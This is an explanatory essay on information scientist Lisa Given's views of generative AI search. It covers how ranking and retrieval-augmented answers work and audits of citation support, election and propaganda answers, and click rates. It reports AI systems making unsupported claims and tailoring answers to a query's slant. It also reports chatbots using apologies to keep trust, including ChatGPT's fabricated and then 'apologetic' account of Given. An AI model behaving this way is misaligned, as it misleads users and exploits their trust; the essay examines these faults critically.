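# Lisa Given on generative AI and the future of search engines

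## Lisa Given's writing on search and the change it describes

Lisa M. Given is a professor of information sciences at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies how people look for and use information. In a September 2023 article for Google's 25th birthday, she and three colleagues expected AI-written summaries to become an ordinary part of the results page. They worried that errors could spread if summaries came without their source material, that readers could start to trust the summaries blindly, and that more of the content worth reading could require a fee.

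They described a move from traditional search to generative search. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the reader chooses among them. In generative search, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) writes an answer, usually from pages the system has just retrieved.

### Career and field

Given's field is human information behaviour, the study of how people come to need information, where they turn for it (a search engine, a librarian, a neighbour) and whether they use, misread or ignore what they get. In her author note for the web journal LLRX, she describes her interest as the way people use information to make decisions at work and in private life.

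According to RMIT University's profile page, *Lisa M. Given, FASSA, FASIS&T*, she taught library and information studies at the University of Alberta in Canada from 2000 to 2011, then moved to Charles Sturt University in New South Wales, and in 2017 became a dean of research at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne. In 2022 she joined RMIT, where she directs a research platform on social change and, since 2024, has directed the Centre for Human-AI Information Environments, which she co-founded. According to the profile, she was the elected president of the Association for Information Science and Technology, an international society for her field, from 2016 to 2019. She is editor-in-chief of the association's journal and lead author of the 2023 edition of *Looking for Information*, a survey of research on how people engage with information.

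Given's expertise is in readers more than in ranking systems. The 2023 article's first author was Mark Sanderson, RMIT's professor of information retrieval, who works on the engineering side.

### What she has published and said on search

Little of Given's public commentary is about search. The Wheeler Centre's short biography, *Lisa M. Given*, names Australia's social media ban, age checks and online gaming as the subjects that have brought her international press coverage. Most of the items in *Media Coverage & Commentary*, a selected list on her website that runs to December 2025, cover the same subjects. No title on that list mentions Bing Chat, ChatGPT search, AI Overviews or AI Mode, the four products that did most to bring generative search to the public.

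Her main text on the subject is *Google turns 25* (Sanderson, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), published on 4 September 2023 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Given is listed last, after Sanderson, Julian Thomas, who directs the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre, and Kieran Hegarty, a research fellow. Most of the article is a history of access to information, from the public libraries of the 1950s, through the costly databases of the 1990s, to Google. The six short paragraphs on AI at the end include the forecast about summaries, the call to check facts against original sources, and the remarks on complacency and paid access.

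Nothing in the article shows which of the four wrote which sentence, so its claims belong to all of them. Later copies make this shared authorship less clear. RMIT University reprinted extracts on the same day in *Google turns 25, but will AI make it obsolete?* (2023), listing only Sanderson and Given as the experts and omitting the passage on original sources. Given's media list has only her name beside the reprint in *Japan Today* two days later.

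The rest of the record is thin:

- On 24 May 2024 ABC Listen, the audio service of Australia's public broadcaster, ran an item with the title "Artificial intelligence tells Google users to eat rocks". Given includes it in her list of coverage that quotes her. The title reveals the subject and nothing of her opinion.
- In May 2025 she wrote in *The Canberra Times* about Google's plan to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13. Her title called it "a risky move".
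- During 2025 several outlets quoted her in reports on Australia's new age checks for search engines, among them ABC News in July and the *Australian Financial Review* in November. Those rules concern who may search, and have little to do with how an answer comes about.
- She gave a podcast interview to the Australian broadcaster Neil Mitchell. Mitchell, in *How your relationship with the internet is about to change*, summarises the subject as changes in how people search for information and use social media. He introduces her as director of the centre that she co-founded in 2024, so the conversation is no older than that.

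Her scholarly work includes a 2025 study in *New Media & Society*, listed in the bibliography *Lisa M. Given*, of how generative AI tools exploit "feeling rules", the unwritten norms about which emotions to show and when. Its title gives the example of a chatbot apologising for a mistake. Nearly all the material on generative search itself comes from the 2023 article.

### How traditional search ranks pages

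Suppose that somebody wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge.

A traditional search engine does most of its work before anyone asks a question. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies a large part of the web. The engine uses these copies to build an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. When someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, the engine looks up "cooked", "rice", "keeps" and "fridge" and collects the pages on those lists. It gives more weight to rare words such as "rice", which narrow the results more than common words such as "how".

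Sanderson and colleagues credit much of Google's early success to its use of anchor text, the clickable words in links that lead to a page from elsewhere. Google compared the query with these words as well as with the text of the page itself. If a cooking blog links to a government food agency's page with the words "how long leftover rice lasts", those words help the page match a similar query, even if the agency wrote only of "storage of prepared grains".

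Matching still leaves thousands of candidates, and this is where PageRank comes in. The 2023 article sums it up as counting web links. More exactly, PageRank counts the links that point to a page, and weights each one by the standing of the page it comes from. In its classic form the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages in the index, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. In a very small web, a page with a score of 0.010 and two links passes 0.005 to each of its targets, before multiplication by d. A page with a score of 0.300 and a hundred links passes only 0.003. A link from a low-scoring page with few links can therefore add more to a page's score than a link from a high-scoring page with many.

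Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with equal values and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. A page's final score is the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on it if she clicked links at random but jumped to a random page 15% of the time.

Google has since added many other signals, including machine learning, which it has used for years, so AI was part of search before generative search. The Conversation pointed out in early 2023, when Microsoft and Google were racing to release chatbots, that AI algorithms already ordered Google's results.

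The woman with the rice gets a list. The first result might advise one day in the fridge and the third might advise four. She opens both, sees that one comes from a food agency and the other from a recipe site, and decides for herself.

### How generative search writes an answer

A language model can answer the rice question without searching, using patterns it learned in training. ChatGPT worked this way when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Its knowledge stopped at the date of its training data, and it did not base any sentence on a particular page.

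Generative search mostly relies on a different method, retrieval-augmented generation. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* defines it as combining text generation with information retrieved from outside sources, so that an answer can draw on material beyond the model's training data. Oleg Zendel, who researches search systems at RMIT University, confirmed in the university's *Should you trust Google's AI Overview?* that Google's summaries work this way, but added that access to current pages does not make an answer accurate.

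For the rice question the steps go roughly as follows.

1. The system turns the question into several searches. It might look for "cooked rice fridge how many days", "leftover rice food poisoning" and "reheating rice safely".
2. A search engine runs each of them against its index and ranks the results, much as it would for a person.
3. Software selects pages or passages and places them, together with the question, in the model's context, meaning the text that the model can take into account at one time. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for their content, told Communications of the ACM that this loading step is why an index alone no longer suffices.
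4. The model writes a short answer from that material, and the service shows it with links to some of the pages.

In generative search, the system selects from the sources before the reader sees them, a task she used to do herself, and gives her one paragraph. It may advise one day, four days, or "one to four days". It may also leave out the disagreement between the food agency and the recipe site, and she cannot tell whether it has unless she opens the links.

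This chain failed in the rock-eating episode of May 2024. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that Google's summaries were recommending that people eat one to three rocks a day, and traced the advice to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The system had found a relevant page but restated its joke as advice. Google said in *AI Overviews* that practically nobody had searched for the question before the screenshots spread, and that it needed to handle nonsensical queries and satire better. That defence is partly fair, because an unusual question leaves few pages to retrieve, so a single bad one can supply the whole answer. But a list of links would have shown *The Onion*'s name beside the headline.

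Generative search also changes the purpose of ranking. Ryen White of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that the familiar list of ten links suits the limits of human attention. A model could process thousands or millions of documents, and they would not have to be in order.

### The forecast of 2023 and the record since

The four authors expected short summaries above the search results to "become common" and people to read those instead of looking through pages themselves. They did not say when this would happen or what would count as "common".

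It was a reasonable prediction. Microsoft had launched Bing Chat, which put OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine, in February 2023, seven months before the article. Google was already testing generated summaries under the name Search Generative Experience, though early in 2024 Value the Markets' *One Tech Tip* still described the test as an experiment that people had to sign up for. By then Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot.

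Google released the summaries to the US public as AI Overviews in May 2024, and to Australians towards the end of that year. OpenAI, which had tested a search product called SearchGPT, added web search to ChatGPT on 31 October 2024, at first for paying subscribers. Tom's Guide's *Chatbots are turning into search engines and the internet is conflicted* reported that SearchGPT had live access to weather, news, sports and stocks, everyday lookups for which people had used Google and Bing.

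Google followed in 2025 with AI Mode, a conversational version of its search that generates an answer and accepts follow-up questions. It opened to all users in the United States in May, and in July it was still available only there and in India. It launched in Australia on 8 October 2025, nearly a year after AI Overviews, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google's AI Mode* (2025).

Google's AI search features gained users quickly. In July 2025 Google said AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users in over 200 countries and territories, up from 1.5 billion a quarter earlier. AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the autumn of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. By July 2026 it had passed one billion monthly users, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. AI Mode's growth was less steep than these two figures suggest, because the first counts daily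 users and the second counts monthly users. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) also said that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, which makes later separate counts harder to interpret.

These are Google's own figures. Google puts the AI Overviews there, so a "user" may not have wanted one. Two billion monthly users is therefore a measure of exposure and little evidence of preference.

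The share of searches that show a summary is a better measure of how common summaries are, but the evidence for it is older. Semrush, a digital marketing platform, told Communications of the ACM that AI Overviews appeared on nearly 20% of Google queries in May 2025, up from 6% in January. That share is consistent with the figure of two billion users, because someone who searches ten times a month would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one summary if each search had an independent 20% chance of producing one. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the subject, and Semrush saw especially sharp growth in travel, health and science.

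More recent evidence is consistent with this but includes no percentage. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, wrote that someone looking up "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, would probably see AI-generated text at the top of the results. The ADM+S Centre found that only Google displayed AI summaries prominently on its main results page, while Bing and DuckDuckGo kept theirs in companion apps.

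The narrower prediction came true within about two years. The other half of the sentence, that people would read the summary instead of digging, is about behaviour, so we can't settle it by counting users.

### Whether generative search is replacing traditional search

In their 2023 article, Sanderson and colleagues asked whether AI would make Google obsolete or enhance it, and described the two as "increasingly entwined". The common word "replace" does not come from that article. Sanderson returned to the question without his co-authors on 26 May 2026, in RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?* "Is search dead? No, but it now plays a partnership role with AI," he said. He explained that an AI tool often turns a question into multiple web searches and bases its answer on the documents they return. Most generative search would therefore not work without a search index.

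Sanderson did think that keyword searching was on its way out. He said the idea dated from 1952, when it offered a way round the difficulties of library catalogues, and that after 70 years of dominance it was "being replaced". People no longer have to guess which words a useful page will contain. Longer queries support his view. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reported Pichai's statement in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones.

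Zendel had made a similar argument when AI Mode reached Australia, saying that it "isn't replacing search, it's extending it" because ordinary links are still included. In the same article, the ADM+S Centre described the product as giving users AI-generated summaries "instead of traditional search results". Both descriptions are defensible, since the system still contains links but readers see the summary first.

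Google's own case against "replacing" is that people search more than before. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of queries was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years. Revenue from search and related products rose 12% to $63.35 billion. This is good evidence that Google's search business is not shrinking, but weaker evidence about traditional search, because the growth figure does not separate old-style searches from questions to AI Mode, where a single enquiry can include several follow-ups. The Decoder also warned that more queries do not necessarily mean more visits to websites.

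Search industry observers drew different conclusions from the same earnings call. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, saw AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search becoming one product. Montti (2026), in *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, thought the future Google described could marginalize classic search. The two readings are compatible, since a merged product can still push the list of links further down the page. Semrush, which sells marketing tools to companies worried about this change, expects visitors from AI search to outnumber those from traditional search in 2028. White guessed that human use of search engines may already have peaked, while use by AI agents grows.

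"Replacing" is therefore too strong a word for what is happening to search engines, but it roughly describes the change in where readers look first on the results page. The word also overstates how settled people's habits are. *Just Checking* (2025) describes research by Mayerhofer and colleagues on "blending", in which people move back and forth between search engines and chatbots. Users can also still get the plain list by switching off AI-generated answers on the results page, as an academic explained in *I don't want AI in my online search* (2026), written for CNA in November 2026.

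## Can readers see where an answer comes from?

The 2023 article covers the worry about sources in only a few sentences. Sanderson and colleagues noted that generative AI gets things wrong, and pointed to ChatGPT's "hallucinations", fluent statements with no basis in fact. They argued that misinformation would get worse if nobody revised "inaccurate or incomplete search summaries", or if the summaries were paraphrased further and reached readers without source material. They concluded that checking facts against original sources would "remain as important as ever".

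The authors' claim is conditional, and either condition is enough. An error can remain in an answer that shows links if nobody corrects it, and a summary can lose its links when somebody copies it to another page. The authors did not write that generative search hides its sources, which would have been untrue of Bing Chat because it already showed links in mid-2023.

### What transparency can mean

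A search service can be open about its sources in three ways. It can show links, make sure that each linked page contains what the answer credits to it (citation support), and show readers why it chose those pages over others.

Take an invented answer to the question about cooked rice, with four sentences and three citations:

| Sentence in the answer | Cited page | Advice on that page |
|---|---|---|
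| Refrigerate cooked rice within an hour. | Food agency | Within an hour |
| It keeps there for four days. | Hospital leaflet | One day |
| Reheat it until it is steaming hot. | Cooking magazine | Until steaming hot |
| Do not reheat it twice. | None | None |

Citations support two of the answer's four sentences, or 50%. Two of the three citations are accurate, or 67%. If the system dropped the link to the hospital leaflet, all its remaining citations would be accurate, but half of the answer would still lack support.

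Neither number measures whether an answer is true. The advice against reheating twice may be sound even though it has no citation, and an answer that accurately repeated a page's errors would score 100% on both.

### Most answers now show links

In June 2023, generative AI systems still differed in whether they cited sources. Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, put the same 48 queries to three systems every day for a week. The free version of ChatGPT cited no sources, while Bing Chat and Perplexity, another AI search service, cited about five per answer.

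By spring 2026, links were standard in Google's summaries. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that all 7,583 AI Overviews they collected had at least one citation, and that a typical one had eight.

Even with a row of links, readers must work out which page supports which statement. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, examined more than 17,000 Google results from Australia, collected between April and June 2025, for searches on political issues, elections, politicians and political news. According to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), summaries on political issues had the most extensive explanations but often no prominent links within the text. A typical overview in Xu and colleagues' sample contained 12 factual claims, so matching claims to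 links by hand would be slow. One of the study's suggestions was that Google show how many sources each citation icon represents.

### Do the linked pages support the answer?

In an early audit in 2023, Liu and colleagues found poor citation support in Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported only about 52% of the sentences, and about 75% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. Li and Sinnamon, who summarise that audit, looked at what kinds of websites the systems cited and did not test citation support themselves.

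For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31%. The journalists rated whole answers, and one bad sentence can count against a whole answer, so these percentages will be higher than the percentage of bad sentences in the same material.

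Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google, split the resulting AI overviews into 98,020 factual claims, and had a language model check each claim against the pages its overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for the remaining 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its own source, the spacecraft would only loop around it. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones in fewer than 3%.

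The true rate may be lower because the researchers did not read cited posts and videos on social platforms. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the crawler reached them, which made some correct forecasts look false.

The test was lenient in another respect. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it and none contradicted it, whereas Liu and colleagues compared each sentence with its own citations. In the rice example, the advice against reheating twice has no citation, but it would pass if the food agency's page included it. Because the methods differ, the gap between the two audits' results may not be entirely due to progress, but it is so wide that some of it probably is.

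NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes Google's response to the finding. The company said an overview sometimes draws on multiple pages and can go beyond the user's request by running several related searches and combining the results. That may explain how a claim ends up without a matching link, but it doesn't make the claim easier for readers to check.

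Xu and colleagues found little connection between the credibility of the cited pages and the share of supported claims, so better sources alone would not solve the problem. An answer can also be well supported but incomplete. Health overviews did best in their audit, with 94.8% of claims supported. Yet *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, cites an audit of baby care and pregnancy questions in which the vast majority of overviews left out basic medical safeguards. An audit that checks only the sentences in an answer cannot detect a missing warning, so most of these figures do not measure this kind of omission, which the 2023 article's word "incomplete" covers.

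Some evidence also supports the fear that search engines are paraphrasing text that AI has already paraphrased. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported AI-generated pages among the sources that four popular generative search engines cited on politics, health and the environment. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, cites Allaham and Diakopoulos, whose detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-generated page is not necessarily wrong. Still, the figure suggests that summaries of summaries are already fairly common. None of these studies followed an error from one copy to the next, so how fast misinformation grows this way remains unknown.

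### Why these pages and not others

Google describes the citations in AI Overviews as coming from top web results. Xu and colleagues compared them with the ordinary first page of results for the same query. Nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear there, and only about 32% were among the top five results. Readers who scroll down to check an overview will often not find its sources in the list, and Google does not explain the difference.

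Cited sites that were missing from the first page of results scored slightly higher for credibility than cited sites that appeared there, on a scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and crowd ratings of websites. Cited sites as a whole averaged 0.73 and first-page links 0.61, partly because half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. The first three links averaged 0.75, so someone who used to open only the top few results gained nothing in source quality from the overview.

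Weinbrand's study raises a related problem: Google gives no explanation when it withholds a summary. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an overview, although Google had publicly suggested that it would limit overviews for hard news. Other searches, most often about political figures and sensitive topics, returned only a notice that no overview was available. The ADM+S Centre reported Weinbrand's objection that users could not tell whether reliable information was lacking, the system had reached a technical limit, or Google had decided against a summary.

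In the second Australian study, Kasianenko and colleagues looked at how the wording of a query changes the answer. They collected Google results for a week in January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. One claims that aircraft trails ("chemtrails") are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate, and the other claims that 15-minute cities are a plan to monitor and control residents. For each theory, they compared neutral queries with queries a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

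Overviews for the believers' queries mostly rejected the theories, but briefly, often with little more than the word "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, the newer of the two theories, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One overview cited a page that sold a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. These results cover only two topics in one week, so they don't establish how common such faults are across Google's searches.

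A Google spokesperson replied that the overviews work like traditional search, trying to match web content "to the words in your query". The spokesperson also said that the vast majority are accurate and that Google uses errors to improve its systems. Google partly concedes the researchers' point by saying that the overviews try to match the words in a query. If the system matches a suspicious question to pages with the same vocabulary, the reader's suspicion affects which sources it uses, and the overview doesn't show this.

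Li and Sinnamon found something similar in 2023. They queried Bing Chat and Perplexity about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media, and about 81% of the answers supported the view expressed in the query. More than 40% of the citations on renewable energy led to business websites. Across all four topics, under 6% of citations led to academic publishers or educational institutions, and the sources included essay-writing services and a high school biology assignment.

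### Answers to voters' questions

Voting rules are a good test of sourcing because an official page with the right answer nearly always exists. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, questioned six AI models about elections in ten US states. They asked in English and Spanish in June 2026, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

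Among the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29% had a flaw. In 16%, the core was right but the answer left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Another 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November instead of 3 November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The overall rate of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

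The number and kind of pages cited did not help to tell good answers from bad. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed greatly in both, yet performed about equally well. Muse Spark's answers were no less accurate when they cited social media.

The 29% figure comes from hard cases, since de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. They asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

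Other tests from the first half of 2026 also found problems. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined 402 answers collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February. It found that the two services had improved since the previous autumn but still directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also reported a 90% failure rate, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is a poor measure of how often voters would get wrong facts.

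OpenAI has since changed where ChatGPT gets this information. The company announced in October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that US users now receive registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. For questions with one official answer, providing checked data is probably a better remedy than adding more links.

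### Ranked lists compared with generated answers

Traditional search is an imperfect standard. Google has never published its full ranking criteria, so readers don't know why the first ten links came first. Kasianenko and colleagues collected search results for believers' queries, and these also contained YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the conspiracy theories. But Li and Sinnamon pointed out that a reader can easily skip an essay mill in a list of links, whereas a generated answer already includes the mill's content in its text.

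In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared the two kinds of search. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

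The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than the lists of links, while the AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the lists. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

To compare generated answers with lists of search results, NPR counted only the most serious failures. A generated answer failed if it did not challenge the false story at all. A first page of results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one sound article and nine false ones passed, even if a reader would never have opened the sound one. Some chatbot answers repeated a false story but added a useful caution, and NPR did not count these as debunks. Meta AI, for example, accepted a false report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and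 mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The experiment covered only state propaganda, in English.

It does suggest that the newest chatbots can handle doubtful sources better than their reputation implies. That reputation has some basis. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard's own monitoring, which found that ten leading chatbots' rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025.

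Google told NPR that its products had done well. It objected to the method, saying that many "failed" answers included useful context and links and that such queries are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Anthropic, whose Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers, said it designs Claude to note when claims are in dispute. Microsoft said it encourages users "to review sources for accuracy", much as the 2023 article did. Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed queries that NPR passed on, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. Such corrections meet one of the article's conditions, but Bing's came after journalists had found the errors.

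## Do people still check and compare what they find?

Microsoft advises readers to review sources, but Sanderson and colleagues were not sure that they would. They called it a "key challenge" to keep people from becoming so complacent that they "blindly trust the generated outputs", but cited no research on how readers behave.

Their worry combines three claims that need different evidence. People may check less, which would show in what they click. They may believe more of what they read, which researchers can test by showing a summary to some people and not to others. They may lose the skill of judging sources, which would take years to notice. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, someone who reads that cooked rice keeps for four days may doubt the whole answer, so she ignores the links and throws the rice away.

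### Apologies and other social conventions

In March 2023, six months before the Google article, Given described one reason for misplaced trust. In *AI tools are generating convincing misinformation*, which she wrote alone for The Conversation, she argued that AI tools use social conventions, including apologies, to gain people's trust. She gave the example of companion chatbots, which she thought were particularly believable because their developers often want them to respond with empathy.

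Given also asked ChatGPT what she was best known for. The answer started well, then credited her with books by other people and with editing a journal she had never edited. When she objected, its reply was "deeply apologetic" but contained more errors. It named her as co-editor of a book to which she had contributed one chapter, and left out *Looking for Information*, her most popular book.

The apology did not restore her trust, which she had lost after the first answer. She could spot every error from memory, but a student with the same question would have seen a plausible list, at least one real book title and an apology that looked like a correction. This was a single conversation with an early chatbot, so it illustrates how a chatbot can keep a user's trust despite its errors, but not how often this happens.

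In that article, Given advised readers to check whether the sources exist, whether the tool presents them fairly and accurately, and whether it has left out important details.

Given developed the idea about apologies in her 2025 study of feeling rules, a term that the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced in the 1970s. *Journal Articles*, a list on Given's website, names Sarah Polkinghorne and Alexa Ridgway as her co-authors. Given (2025) summarised the study for general readers in May 2025 in *Google is rolling out its Gemini AI chatbot to kids under 13*. Her team examined a range of chatbots, including ChatGPT, the companion app Replika, and Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The team found that these systems mirror the unwritten rules of social life, such as thanking someone who holds a door open or saying sorry after bumping into a stranger. By mimicking such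 niceties, she wrote, the systems "are designed to gain our trust".

The claim about design is harder to establish than the finding about behaviour, which is easy to accept. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which kinds of chatbot apology users prefer, points to a simpler explanation. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their skill at apologising is unsurprising. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a pleasant tone even if nobody set out to win trust.

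Examining chatbots cannot show how readers respond to them either. Researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong answer, one with an apology and one without, and count how many people in each group checked the next answer. *Who's Sorry Now* examines which kind of apology people prefer, but a preference would not show whether they check later answers, since people can like an apology and still doubt the facts that follow.

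Feeling rules also explain more about chatbots than about search pages, because a reader can object to an answer in ChatGPT or AI Mode and get a polite reply or an apology, which isn't possible with an AI Overview. As Google merges its summaries with AI Mode, more searches will allow that kind of exchange.

### Children and Gemini

Given applied the argument to children in the same May 2025 article. Google planned to offer Gemini to under-13s through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts. Access would be on by default, so parents who objected would have to turn it off.

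Lisa Given expected young children to struggle to tell the original material a search engine retrieves from the text a chatbot generates. They might believe the chatbot was a person, or trust a false answer because it behaved like one. She thought the problem affected adults too, since fake content from chatbots had reportedly fooled lawyers.

The contrast between retrieving and generating has since blurred, because a chatbot that searches the web before answering does both. That probably makes it harder for a child to know what she is reading.

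Given wanted children to check homework facts against reliable sources and parents to review what the chatbot produced. She also called for a legal "digital duty of care" that would require technology companies to deal with harmful content at its source. This would relieve families of some of the work, whereas the 2023 article on Google left checking to the reader.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, reported in *Gemini Under 13* that the extra filters blocked some harmful content but still let through material that younger children were not ready for. It recommended moderate use, always with an adult present, which supports Given's view on supervision. But its assessment concerns unsuitable content more than whether children believe what they are told.

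### What people learn from comparing links

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington made the best-known argument that generated answers weaken the skill of judging sources. *Situating Search* (2022) responded to proposals from Google for search systems that would answer questions as a human expert might. Shah and Bender argued that interacting less with search results could harm people's ability to verify information and learn about its sources.

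They began with why people search, which may be to look up a fact, learn about a subject or investigate a problem. A direct answer suits the first fairly well. For the other two, the variety in a list of results is itself useful.

In their example, a tenant asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular non-profits, and predatory organisations. From a list of results, the tenant can begin to see who works in this field and how they differ. A generated paragraph may draw on any mixture of those pages and hide how varied they are.

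In another example, an American wants the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse and doesn't know that the right number depends on her insurance plan. A librarian would ask about the plan. A list of results would at least show the names of hospitals and insurers, so she might notice that they matter, but a single phone number would give her no such hint.

Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, imagined a medical query that returns links to a university medical centre, the health site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. The reader can judge which to trust on this question and, over time, learn what each source is like. If she gets only an answer, she loses that practice, even when the answer is correct.

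This argument also applies to answers with links. When people suggested that retrieval-augmented generation solved the problem, Bender replied that a summary discourages readers from opening the pages beneath it, and that readers can't easily tell when it has left out something critical.

Other parts of her case are less convincing now. She wrote that a language model used for search is right "just by chance", but chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the state propaganda in NPR's test. Her point about practice, however, does not depend on chatbots making errors, since she also applied it to a perfectly reliable system.

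Bender also thought that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch its mistakes. For this to be true, people would have to be far more vigilant with the less accurate system. In 100 answers, the better system makes five errors and the worse one makes fifty. Even if readers believed all five, they would have to catch 45 of the fifty for the worse system to mislead them no more often. They would more likely stop using the worse system.

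Shah took a milder position on AI Overviews. In The Conversation, he accepted that they could be a good way to get specific facts out of many documents, such as how inflation had affected grocery prices. He was more concerned about searches for ideas, opinions and advice. He added that a reasonable person will suspect an answer that recommends glue on pizza, but may not notice an ordinary factual error.

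Heidi Julien, an information scientist at the University at Buffalo who has published with Given since 2003, rates people's skills lower. In the University at Buffalo's *Expert* (2025), she said that most people have poorly developed digital literacy, that their skills are "just as poor in the AI context", and that relying only on AI for searches could hinder those skills further. Academic librarians can teach students the difference between a chatbot and a search engine, but most people never get such training. Julien wants schools to provide it from the early years, as Finland does.

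Shah and Bender describe a skill that people build by searching, but Julien doubts that most people ever built much of it. If she is right, adults have less of that skill to lose than the 2023 warning implies, and restoring lists of links would not be enough to make them good judges of sources.

### Clicks with and without a summary

The best evidence here on whether people check what they find comes from their browsing records. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let an app track their browsing in March 2025. Pew identified 68,879 unique Google searches, reran them in April to see which produced a summary, and used the records to find out where each person went next.

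| After viewing the results page | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked an ordinary result about half as often when a summary was present. The difference may not be due to the summaries alone, because Google does not show them at random. They appeared for only 8% of searches with one or two words, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types "how many days does rice keep" may need only a number, and so may be less likely to click a result than someone looking for her bank's website, even without a summary.

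An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people click a result after 5% of quick questions and 17% of other searches, and that summaries have no effect on them at all. If quick questions make up three-quarters of the pages with a summary, the click rate on those pages is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 17% = 8%

If quick questions make up only one-sixth of the pages without a summary, the rate there is

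1/6 × 5% + 5/6 × 17% = 15%

This example produces Pew's two figures even though the summaries caused none of the difference. The real difference probably has more than one cause, including the summaries, because a summary that answers the question removes an obvious reason to click. To measure the summaries' effect, researchers would have to hide them from randomly chosen users and compare those users' clicks with everyone else's.

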